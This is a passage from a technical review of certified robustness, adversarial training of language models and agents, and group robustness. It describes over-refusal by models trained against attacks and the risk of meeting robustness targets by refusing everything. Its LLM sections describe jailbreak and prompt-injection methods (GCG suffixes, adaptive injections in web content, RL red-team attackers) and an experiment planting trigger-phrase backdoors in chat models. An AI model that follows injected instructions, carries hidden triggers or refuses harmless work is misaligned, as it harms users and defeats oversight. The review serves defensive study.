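At a limit of 8, MTL-IBP matches the accuracy of PGD training under attack and also provides proofs of robustness, but it loses another 24 points of clean accuracy. Its advantage over plain interval training at this limit is almost entirely in clean accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that careful tuning removed much of the lead that newer methods had claimed at large limits. On an easy task, the loss of accuracy nearly disappears. For MNIST digits with changes of up to a tenth of the pixel range, TAPS reached 99.2% clean and 98.5% certified accuracy.

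Newer MTL-IBP networks do somewhat better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists one with 83.5% clean and 66.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 2. At a limit of 8, the best certified accuracy is still 35.5%, with 57.2% clean accuracy.

Verification has become a large part of the computation. The same competition report covers 60,000 checks on six such networks, each check with a cut-off of 1,000 seconds. Of these, 2,994 timed out, using the equivalent of 35 days on one machine without producing an answer. Timeouts also make the networks hard to rank. At a limit of 2, a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network certified only 60.3% of images, but another 14.3% timed out, compared with 6.6% for the narrower version, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two.

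### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The leading complete verifiers combine bounds with branching. If the bounds are too loose to settle a case, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and calculates tighter bounds for each possibility separately. With 20 undecided ReLUs there can be about a million cases, which is why running time can grow exponentially with network size.

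The annual competition tests these programs on equally priced rented hardware. α,β-CROWN won in 2026. It also beat six other tools in the 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample. A deliberately simple entry, which ran PGD and then computed bounds once without branching, settled 1,551, so a developer can learn a good deal from simple methods before setting up a specialised tool.

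The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. It appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change a single pixel, and the overall total doesn't show how many of the 18 any tool solved. The evidence is firmer for residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which accounted for 400 problems. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved in the whole track, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400, with 100 seconds allowed for each. The record CIFAR-10 model under AutoAttack is roughly 100 times larger than these residual networks.

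Parameter counts alone can be misleading, because the number of inputs an attacker can vary also matters. One competition network had 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The vision transformers took full CIFAR-10 images but had at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% clean accuracy, and the problems allowed each pixel value to change by at most 1.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network. The developer adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

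$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the probability of any other. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, Cohen and colleagues set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, which reduces the formula to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. It falls to 0.64 when $p_A$ is 0.9, and to 0.13 when $p_A$ is 0.6.

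The proof works because the noisy copies of an image and of a slightly altered image overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues identified the network that the alteration harms most among all those with the same $p_A$. Even for that network, a change of length 0.5 in the example only lowers the top-class probability from 0.99 to 0.91. The probability falls to one half at a length of 1.16, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about the network.

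A radius of 1.16 limits the total length of the change, so an attacker who alters many pixels can alter each one only slightly. A change spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image would move each value by less than 1 on the 0–255 scale. Moving every value by 4, as the ImageNet leaderboard allows, gives a total length of about 6.1.

The method works with any network, however large. The developer only adds noise to the training images, without searching for damaging inputs, so training takes little more computation than usual. Certifying an image is slow because nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the likely class and another 100,000 to estimate $p_A$, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image, so they certified only 500.

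Using fewer copies reduces the largest radius that can be certified. Even if every copy gets the same label, at noise of 0.5 this radius is 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.23 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. Giving an answer without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the system then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can force the system to abstain by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, although such a change can't make it give a wrong answer.

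| Euclidean length of change | Certified accuracy, ImageNet | Clean accuracy of the same classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

An undefended network of the same architecture gets about 76% of ImageNet images right. These results date from 2019. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes smoothing as the strongest certification method but still names the time needed for prediction and certification as its main weakness. Adversarial training adds no computation to a prediction, so a busy service would need far more computation over its lifetime with smoothing.

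### Tree ensembles on tabular data

Certificates are much easier to obtain for decision trees, which are common in finance and healthcare. A tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether a payment exceeds 500. An attacker who can shift the amount by 20 can move any payment between 480 and 520 across that threshold. Robust training accounts for such shifts and favours thresholds with few records nearby. A solver can then check exactly whether any allowed change alters the combined vote of many trees.

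Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, timed the whole process on six datasets with up to 10,000 records each. They first chose a perturbation limit for each dataset, then trained and tuned eight kinds of model, and finally verified them. On card-payment fraud data, six kinds finished:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Verified worst-case accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
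| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary random forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 76% | 3% | 2.2 |
| Groot forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 |
| Robust random forest | 76% | 73% | 2.2 |
| Robust boosted trees | 74% | 41% | 3.1 |
| Robust Boost | 78% | 78% | 2,823 |

Gerlach and colleagues consider Groot and robust random forests the most efficient methods. Groot took eight times as long to train as an ordinary forest, but training still took under three seconds, and clean accuracy didn't fall.

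The fraud result should be treated with some caution. Gerlach and colleagues chose the limit so that about 10% of attacks would succeed against an ordinary forest, yet the ordinary forest in the table lost 87% of its correct answers. They also warn that a model can look robust by mostly predicting the more common class, and accuracy alone doesn't show how many frauds a model catches. On other data there was little to gain. On the Adult dataset, an ordinary forest and Groot both had 84% worst-case accuracy. A developer should verify the robustness of a well-tuned ordinary forest before trying a robust training method.

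Groot and robust random forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while Robust Boost took about a tenth as long to verify as to train. Boosted trees were generally faster to verify than forests. Tuning requires verifying every candidate model, so a method that trains in seconds can still be slow to develop. Verification time also rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Gerlach and colleagues suggest choosing the perturbation limit using a forest with a tenth of the trees, which made that stage between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

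### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate covers only one input. Izza and Marques-Silva's *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* proves that a classifier with continuous features can't be robust everywhere unless it gives every input the same label, because wherever the label changes, two almost identical inputs get different labels. In the paper's example, a one-feature classifier labels all five training points correctly, but its boundary is at 0.695, so shifting the point at 0.7 down by 0.006 changes its label. The paper concludes that tests on sample inputs can't establish that a model as a whole is robust.

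They are right about the model as a whole, but they treat every possible input as equally relevant, including images of pure static. Certified accuracy on a test set is still a fair estimate for new inputs of the same kind. An operator who needs assurance about one decision can run the verifier on the input received. This works even if someone has already altered that input within the limit, because the original is then within the same limit of the altered version and must have the same label.

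The certified label can also be wrong. A verifier can prove that a network labels a picture of a cat "dog" under every allowed perturbation. If an allowed perturbation makes a horse look like a dog to people, the certificate still guarantees the label "horse".

A guarantee doesn't cover changes outside the certified set, and these sets are often very small. One competition benchmark checks whether an indoor-object classifier's output stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Mao and colleagues considered only limits on how much each pixel value can change, because no practical certified training method with exact guarantees exists for other measures. They also tested how networks certified on MNIST handled natural corruptions. Certified training helped a lot with some corruptions and did harm with others, and it failed on changes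 in brightness.

The proof also covers only the verified network, not the model that produces its inputs. In a competition benchmark on medical safety and chatbot disclosure, a language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters uses them to label the sentence. The verifier checks the classifier on every input within a box around the numbers for known rephrasings. If the numbers for a new rephrasing fall outside the box, the certificate doesn't apply to it.

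Verifiers can have faults. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with limited precision, so rounding adds uncertainty. One long-term goal that Ladner and colleagues name is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

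## Does adversarial training protect language models and agents?

Adversarial training makes language models much harder to attack with the kinds of text used in training, but an attacker who keeps revising the text still often succeeds. On simple classification tasks, five rounds of training can cut an attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Agents, which are language models that browse the web or operate other software for a user, are harder to protect. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents with malicious instructions planted in web content. The most resistant agent followed the instructions in 31% of tasks when the attacker had up to 64 attempts.

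### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but can only replace a token with a different one. The gradient gives a direction in which the loss rises, but a small step in that direction usually ends at a point that matches no token. PGD therefore doesn't work directly on text, and the attacker has to try replacements. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to choose ten tokens to add to a prompt.

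Text also has no natural perturbation set. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed tokens is a poor guide to whether the right answer has changed. Many experiments avoid this problem by allowing the attacker only to append a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the prompt. This limits the search, but real attackers can rewrite the whole request or spread it over several messages.

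Sometimes the right answer is unclear even without an attack. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how people break banks' encryption. The user may want history, academic cryptography or instructions for a crime. A model trained to refuse all such questions would also turn away historians and students.

The two failures that matter most are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to grant a harmful request that it would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows an attacker's instructions instead of the legitimate ones, often because the attacker has hidden instructions in material that the model handles for someone else, such as a web page or an email. For example, an agent summarising product reviews might find a review containing an instruction to forward the user's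 messages. The same instruction would be legitimate if the user had typed it, so the model has to consider where text comes from as well as its content.

### Three ways to find damaging inputs

The most direct form of adversarial training searches for token sequences that make the model fail, so its training examples are prompts an attacker could send. R2D2, the best-known method of this kind, keeps a pool of successful attacks, updates it as the model changes, and trains the model to respond correctly to them. The search takes a lot of computing because it has to run the model on many candidate token replacements.

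Another approach alters the numbers inside the model. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer turns these lists into new ones, called activations. Embeddings and activations can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. The developer minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, h_i+\delta, y_i)\Big],$$

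where $h_i$ stands for the embeddings or activations that the input $x_i$ produces, $\delta$ is a change to them within the perturbation set $S$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the worst case. The changes needn't correspond to any possible text. Training may therefore protect against changes that no attacker could cause, and miss prompts that move the activations further than $S$ allows.

The newest approach uses a second language model to write the attacks. Both models learn through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The attacker earns reward when its text works, and the defender earns it by resisting. The attacker adapts as the defender improves, and it can try any strategy it can put into words. The computing needed depends on the size of both models and the number of practice conversations, so no simple formula gives the amount.

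He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, compared searched prompts with altered embeddings and altered activations. They counted about $2ND$ arithmetic operations for a forward pass on $D$ tokens through a model with $N$ parameters. As with image networks, each search step takes as much computation as two forward passes, and a standard training step takes as much as three. $K$ search steps on the embeddings, followed by an update of a small added module, take about $(4K+8)ND$ operations. With ten search steps, this is eight times the computation of a standard training step, close to the figure for image classifiers.

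He and colleagues trained three models to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The table gives trillions of operations per 512-token example and the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose a damaging suffix.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion parameters: operations | GCG success | Qwen, 3 billion: operations | GCG success | Pythia, 1.4 billion: operations | GCG success |
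| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | – | 97% | – | 99% | – | 97% |
| Searched prompts (R2D2) | 3,750 | 58% | 331 | 35% | 162 | 19% |
| Altered embeddings | 185 | 8% | 76 | 35% | 32 | 19% |
| Altered activations | 167 | 2% | 66 | 10% | 29 | 14% |
| Low-rank method | 140 | 15% | 39 | 26% | 20 | 33% |

Training on altered activations gave the strongest protection against GCG on all three models and took between a fifth and a twentieth as much computing as R2D2. A standard training step on the Llama model takes about 25 trillion operations. Training on altered activations takes roughly seven times as many, and R2D2 about 150 times as many. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds, but that would widen the gap in computing.

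The paper's own low-rank method freezes the model, trains only a small correction to its activations, and searches for damaging changes on a trimmed copy. Compared with full training on altered activations, it needed 30% fewer operations on average and 57–74% less peak memory. The memory saving could let a developer train a model that would otherwise not fit on the available hardware. But on every model, GCG succeeded more often against the low-rank method than against full training, and on the Qwen model even random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time. Trimming the copy further severely weakened the defence. GCG succeeded against the Pythia model 33% of the time when a quarter of the neurons were removed from certain layers of its copy, and 89% of the time when half were removed. Weak searches cause the same problem in single-step training of image networks.

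These experiments used classifiers with two possible answers, so the table is better evidence about content filters than about chatbots. He and colleagues propose testing open-ended text next.

### Model size and computing

Larger models need fewer adversarial examples to become robust, but each example takes more computing. This is the main result of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough study of the question. The study used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion.

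Four of the six classification tasks used ordinary text: spotting spam, rating film reviews, and choosing the more helpful or the more harmless of two conversations. In the other two, the model judged whether two passwords matched or which of two words was longer. A seventh task measured whether Qwen chat models refused harmful questions. The attacks added ten random tokens, ten tokens chosen by GCG, or 25 tokens chosen by BEAST, a search that doesn't need the model's gradients.

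Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on word length, size made no difference. Larger chat models resisted harmful questions better, but they had already had safety training.

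In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples using the current model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained on 1,000 examples, at most 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, which kept the total computing roughly similar. They also strengthened the attack from 8 to 64 search steps as training went on, because otherwise it hardly ever succeeded in later rounds.

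Adversarial training worked well on the chosen tasks. GCG's success rate fell below 20% within five rounds on several tasks, and further training reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. This took little computation compared with pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of general text. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the pretraining computation succeeded half the time at first. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

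For the largest Pythia model, that attack takes about $2 \times 10^{16}$ operations. The attack would run for just under a minute, and the training for about eight minutes, at the speed Bartoldson and colleagues assumed for an H100 card in their study of image classifiers. A production chatbot would need far more training because it has to handle many more kinds of request than a spam filter.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published results to measure how the computation needed for defence grows with model size. For eight Pythia models on the spam task, the computation needed to reduce GCG's success rate to 10% grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much computation for defence, but ten times as much for pretraining, because all the Pythia models were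 trained on the same amount of text. The computation for defence was equal to about 0.3% of the pretraining computation for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

This agrees with Howe and colleagues, who compared absolute amounts of computation. A larger model takes more computation to defend, but this is a smaller share of the computation used to create it. The estimate still calls for caution because it comes from a single-author preprint and the largest model had only 2.6 billion parameters, although Canale registered the method before examining the outcomes. Smaller models also trained for more rounds, which may have inflated the computation they used and made the exponent too low. For the four smallest models, which all trained for the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. On the three other tasks Canale analysed, the exponent was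 between 0.35 and 0.49.

### When the attacker spends more too

Howe and colleagues also found that, at every model size, when the computing used for adversarial training doubled, the attacker needed more computing to keep succeeding 2% of the time, but less than double. If both sides doubled their computing, attacks therefore succeeded more often. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that very large models could eventually take more computing to attack than to defend, though this would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested.

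The two amounts of computing also measure different things, because Howe and colleagues measured what is needed to attack one input, whereas the developer trains a model once and it may then serve millions of people. An attacker who needs only one success can justify using a lot of computing to get it. However, the training used GCG, and Howe and colleagues say that a search that needs less computing could shift the balance towards the defender. The results of He and colleagues make this plausible, because altered activations gave better protection for much less computing.

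Adversarial training helped less when the test attack differed from the training attack. Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, but training on random suffixes gave little protection against GCG. Canale checked the published results and found that GCG still succeeded more than 10% of the time against every model trained on random suffixes. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attacker added text near the end of the prompt instead of at the very end, but no model was reliably protected when the text was added at the start.

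In a related experiment, Canale also found that the defence depended on knowing the attack in advance. Canale planted a backdoor in five chat models, so that a secret phrase would set off hidden behaviour, and then tried to remove it by safety training. When the training data included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples were enough. Without the phrase, the backdoor remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

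### Training agents against prompt injection

Developers of commercial agents now train models to attack their own systems. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described automated attackers, trained by reinforcement learning, that look for weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix them before anyone exploits them. In July 2026, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) described a later system, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt to a model, reads the response and revises its next attempt.

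OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defending models and used it to train its production models. This used as much computing as some of its largest post-training runs, which turn a pretrained model into a finished product. OpenAI calls that amount unprecedented for a purely safety-related purpose. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier.

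GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in an outside test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes results from the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection, in which the instructions are placed in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own test used direct injections and a different comparison model, so both results can be correct, but the large improvement on OpenAI's test may not extend to injections in web pages and emails.

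The experiment in *AdvSim2Real* (2026) isolates the effect of adversarial training. It trained web agents in simulated websites against attackers that learned alongside them, then tested the agents against Kimi-K3, a large commercial model that had played no part in training. The attacker could plant only one injection per task.

| Agent | Tasks completed with Kimi-K3 attacking |
| --- | --- |
| Before training against attackers | 23.0% |
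| After one round | 29.7% |
| After two rounds | 30.3% |
| After three rounds | 30.7% |

Without an attack, the untrained agent completed 74.9% of tasks. Training therefore recovered only about 15% of the drop in task completion caused by the attack, and nearly all of that came in the first round. The training attackers were much weaker than Kimi-K3, since the untrained agent still completed 48.1% of tasks against them. A stronger training attacker might improve the agent more, but it would require more computing. The gain carried over to an unfamiliar attacker, so the agent hadn't just memorised the attacks it had seen.

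### One attempt and many attempts

An attack success rate measured over a single attempt can make an agent look much safer than it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat report how Anthropic's models performed when attackers could try repeatedly. The table adds newer figures that Schneier on Security quotes.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
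| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks by Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Developers therefore have to measure the risk from repeated attempts, because they can't calculate it from the success rate for a single attempt.

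A model's safety can also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 was safe in the coding test but not in the graphical interface. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large, but the two finished products differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will face, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Attackers won't choose their scenarios at random, so even that limit is optimistic. The article also reports that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

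BrowseSafe++ shows how much an adaptive attack can change the result. It first tested each agent with a fixed injection on 1,024 tasks, then let the attacker revise the injection in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 64 attempts in all.

| Agent | Fixed injection | Revised injections | Revised, aiming to change something in the application |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
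| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

The fixed injections also gave the wrong ranking of the agents. Kimi K2 looked safer than Sonnet 5, but it was the easiest of the seven to attack once the attacker could adapt. Attacks on the seventh agent, a smaller Gemini model, succeeded 93.6% of the time. The last column matters most to many users, because it covers attacks that change something in an application. Sonnet 5 resisted these far better than attacks that only influenced its answer, which succeeded 40.6% of the time.

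None of the seven agents is Opus 5, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they show that a low attack success rate on fixed injections is weak evidence of safety. A developer can also train a new attacker for each defended model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) did this with an attacker of only 1.5 billion parameters, so the test doesn't have to take much computing. In the harder version of the test, the attacker had already been trained on the test examples.

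### Wrongful refusals and lost capability

For a chatbot or a coding assistant, the equivalent of lower clean accuracy is often refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, on coding requests related to computer security, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. The two models differ in more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't prove that adversarial training caused the extra refusals.

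Even a small increase in wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose a coding assistant receives a million requests, 1,000 of them malicious. If training raises the rate of wrongful refusals by one percentage point, the assistant refuses about 10,000 more harmless requests, while it can block at most 1,000 malicious ones. That may be worthwhile if a single malicious request could do great harm, but not if the attacker could easily get the same help elsewhere.

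A user may want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as an installation guide. An agent trained to ignore every instruction outside the user's message would resist injection very well but fail at this task. Training therefore needs examples of both legitimate and malicious instructions in documents. Canale recommends that a robustness target include limits on refusals of harmless requests and on lost capability, so that a model can't meet the target by refusing everything.

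Adversarial training has lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly in the classification experiments. Howe and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy usually held steady or rose during training. In the experiments by He and colleagues, training on altered activations lowered it from 98% to 95% for Llama, from 100% to 95% for Qwen and from 97% to 96% for Pythia. Training on altered embeddings lowered it by three percentage points for Qwen and did not lower it for the other two. These tasks are easy and have only two possible answers, so accuracy on them could stay high even if more demanding abilities were damaged.

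The agents in AdvSim2Real became slightly better at their tasks after training. Kimi-K3's attacks lowered every trained version's completion rate by at least 47.7 percentage points, so each must have completed at least 77% of tasks without an attack, compared with 74.9% before training. The agents probably improved because training also gave them more practice at the tasks. Developers should check whether the improvement holds outside a simulation before relying on it.

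### Classifiers and extra reasoning

A developer can also screen the main model's inputs and outputs without changing the model. An input classifier checks the prompt and retrieved material for attacks, and an output classifier checks the response for harmful text. The developer can update a classifier in a few days and adjust how readily it blocks requests. But a classifier adds computation to every request, while adversarial training adds none after deployment.

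By a rough calculation, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on altered activations for 100,000 examples would take about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. A classifier with one billion parameters needs about $10^{12}$ operations to read a 512-token prompt, so it would use the same amount after some 16 million requests. Adversarial training can therefore take less computation than a classifier for a large service, but not for a small company. This estimate leaves out staff time and evaluation, which may cost more than the computing.

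Classifiers also make mistakes and can be attacked. GCG fooled He and colleagues' film-review classifiers at least 97% of the time before adversarial training. Content filters are similar classifiers, so adversarial training can be useful for them even if the developer doesn't use it on the main model. The best evidence for adversarial training in language models comes from classifiers.

Simple filters are less promising. Howe and colleagues tried to detect the BEAST attack by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The attack raised the maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and the average perplexity in 9. Any threshold would have missed many attacks or blocked many ordinary texts.

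In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. This helps, but an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed more often than not. The test measured all the safeguards together, so the effect of a classifier alone could be smaller. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, other companies also combine several defences. Microsoft marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from other text, runs a separate detector, and has developed a system called FIDES that controls where information may flow. FIDES applies fixed rules, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, but such rules may also block some legitimate actions.

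Letting a model reason for longer before it answers is another way to use computing for security. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zaremba and colleagues as evidence that this can reliably improve robustness. It requires no retraining, but every answer needs the extra computation. A thousand extra tokens of reasoning from an 8-billion-parameter model take about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations, so a million answers would need about as much extra computation as the adversarial training in the calculation above. Users also have to wait longer. Opus 4.6 had extended reasoning switched on when attacks against it reached the 78.6% success rate, so reasoning alone doesn't stop a persistent attacker. A sensible compromise is to use longer reasoning only before risky actions, such as sending money or deleting files.

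### What the NIST proof shows

Vassilev, a scientist at the standards institute NIST, published his proof in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. It supports a narrower conclusion than the one NIST announced, which was that some prompt can always get an AI system to ignore its restrictions. If the proof did show that, no amount of adversarial training could make a model completely secure.

The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a fixed set of rules can't prove every true mathematical statement. For each prompt that a policy blocks, the proof uses the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits." Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. The statement is therefore true of infinitely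 many blocked prompts.

Suppose the checker could prove the statement for at least one prompt. A program could then go through all prompts and proofs in order and output the first prompt for which it finds a valid proof. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions plus the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 bits when $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program is much shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no such short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is often true.

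Vassilev's conclusion from this, that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without determining that length. A system that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it too but no prompt gets through. A system that accepts only ten fixed commands can also be secure, and it may be useful.

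Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false, so a checker's failure to prove it is not a limitation. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of those to block exists in principle, although nobody could write it out.

The conclusion may still be true of general-purpose chatbots, which have to accept almost any text to be useful, but the results of BrowseSafe++ and AdvSim2Real are better evidence for it than the proof is. Vassilev's theorem also doesn't estimate how common successful prompts are or how much effort it takes to find one, and he points out that it gives attackers no method for doing so. It therefore isn't an argument against adversarial training, which aims to make such prompts rarer and harder to find.

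NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating the defences when one is found, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make a new attack cost more than attackers can afford. This advice doesn't depend on the proof. For adversarial training, it means the developer has to budget for repeated rounds of attack, retraining and evaluation for as long as the model is in use.

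## Does training for the worst-served group or a shifted population pay off?

Training for the worst-served group is worthwhile when the developer knows which group that is and has labelled examples of it. In the best-known experiments, it raised that group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by one to four points. In later studies, simpler measures achieved much of this gain, such as training on equal numbers of examples from each group or tuning standard training more carefully. For populations missing from the training data, training for the worst-served group has done no better than standard training.

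### Choosing the set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest average loss over a set of data distributions, so the result depends on which distributions the developer includes.

One option is to include every distribution close to the training data. In a simple version, each training example can have any weight up to $1/\alpha$ times its usual one. The worst reweighting then puts all the weight on the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha$ = 5%, training minimises the model's average loss on its 50 worst examples. Researchers call this average the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and minimising it requires no information about groups.

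The 50 worst examples, however, may not resemble any population the model will be used on. If 20 of the 1,000 examples have wrong labels, a good model has a high loss on those 20. They can then make up 40% of what the model trains on, instead of 2%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that optimising over such broad sets of distributions can produce overly pessimistic models that are trained for implausible ones.

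The other option is to name the groups and include every mixture of them:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$, and the weights $q_g$ are the shares of the $m$ groups, which add up to 1. A weighted average can't exceed the largest loss in it, so the maximum is the loss of the worst group. This version, called group DRO, suits cases in which the groups stay the same but their shares may change. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026), for example, each group contains patients who had the same combination of medical tests, and the shares may change as clinical practice does.

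Naming the groups during training can greatly improve accuracy for the worst-served group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) trained models on Adult, a dataset of census records, and tested them after a shift in education levels. Accuracy in the worst group was 8% with standard training, 3% with DRO over all nearby distributions, and 56% with group DRO. Changing the setting of DRO over all nearby distributions left its worst-group accuracy near zero.

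### What the exchange looks like

Suppose that 95% of a model's users belong to one group and 5% to another, and that the developer can choose between two models.

| | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
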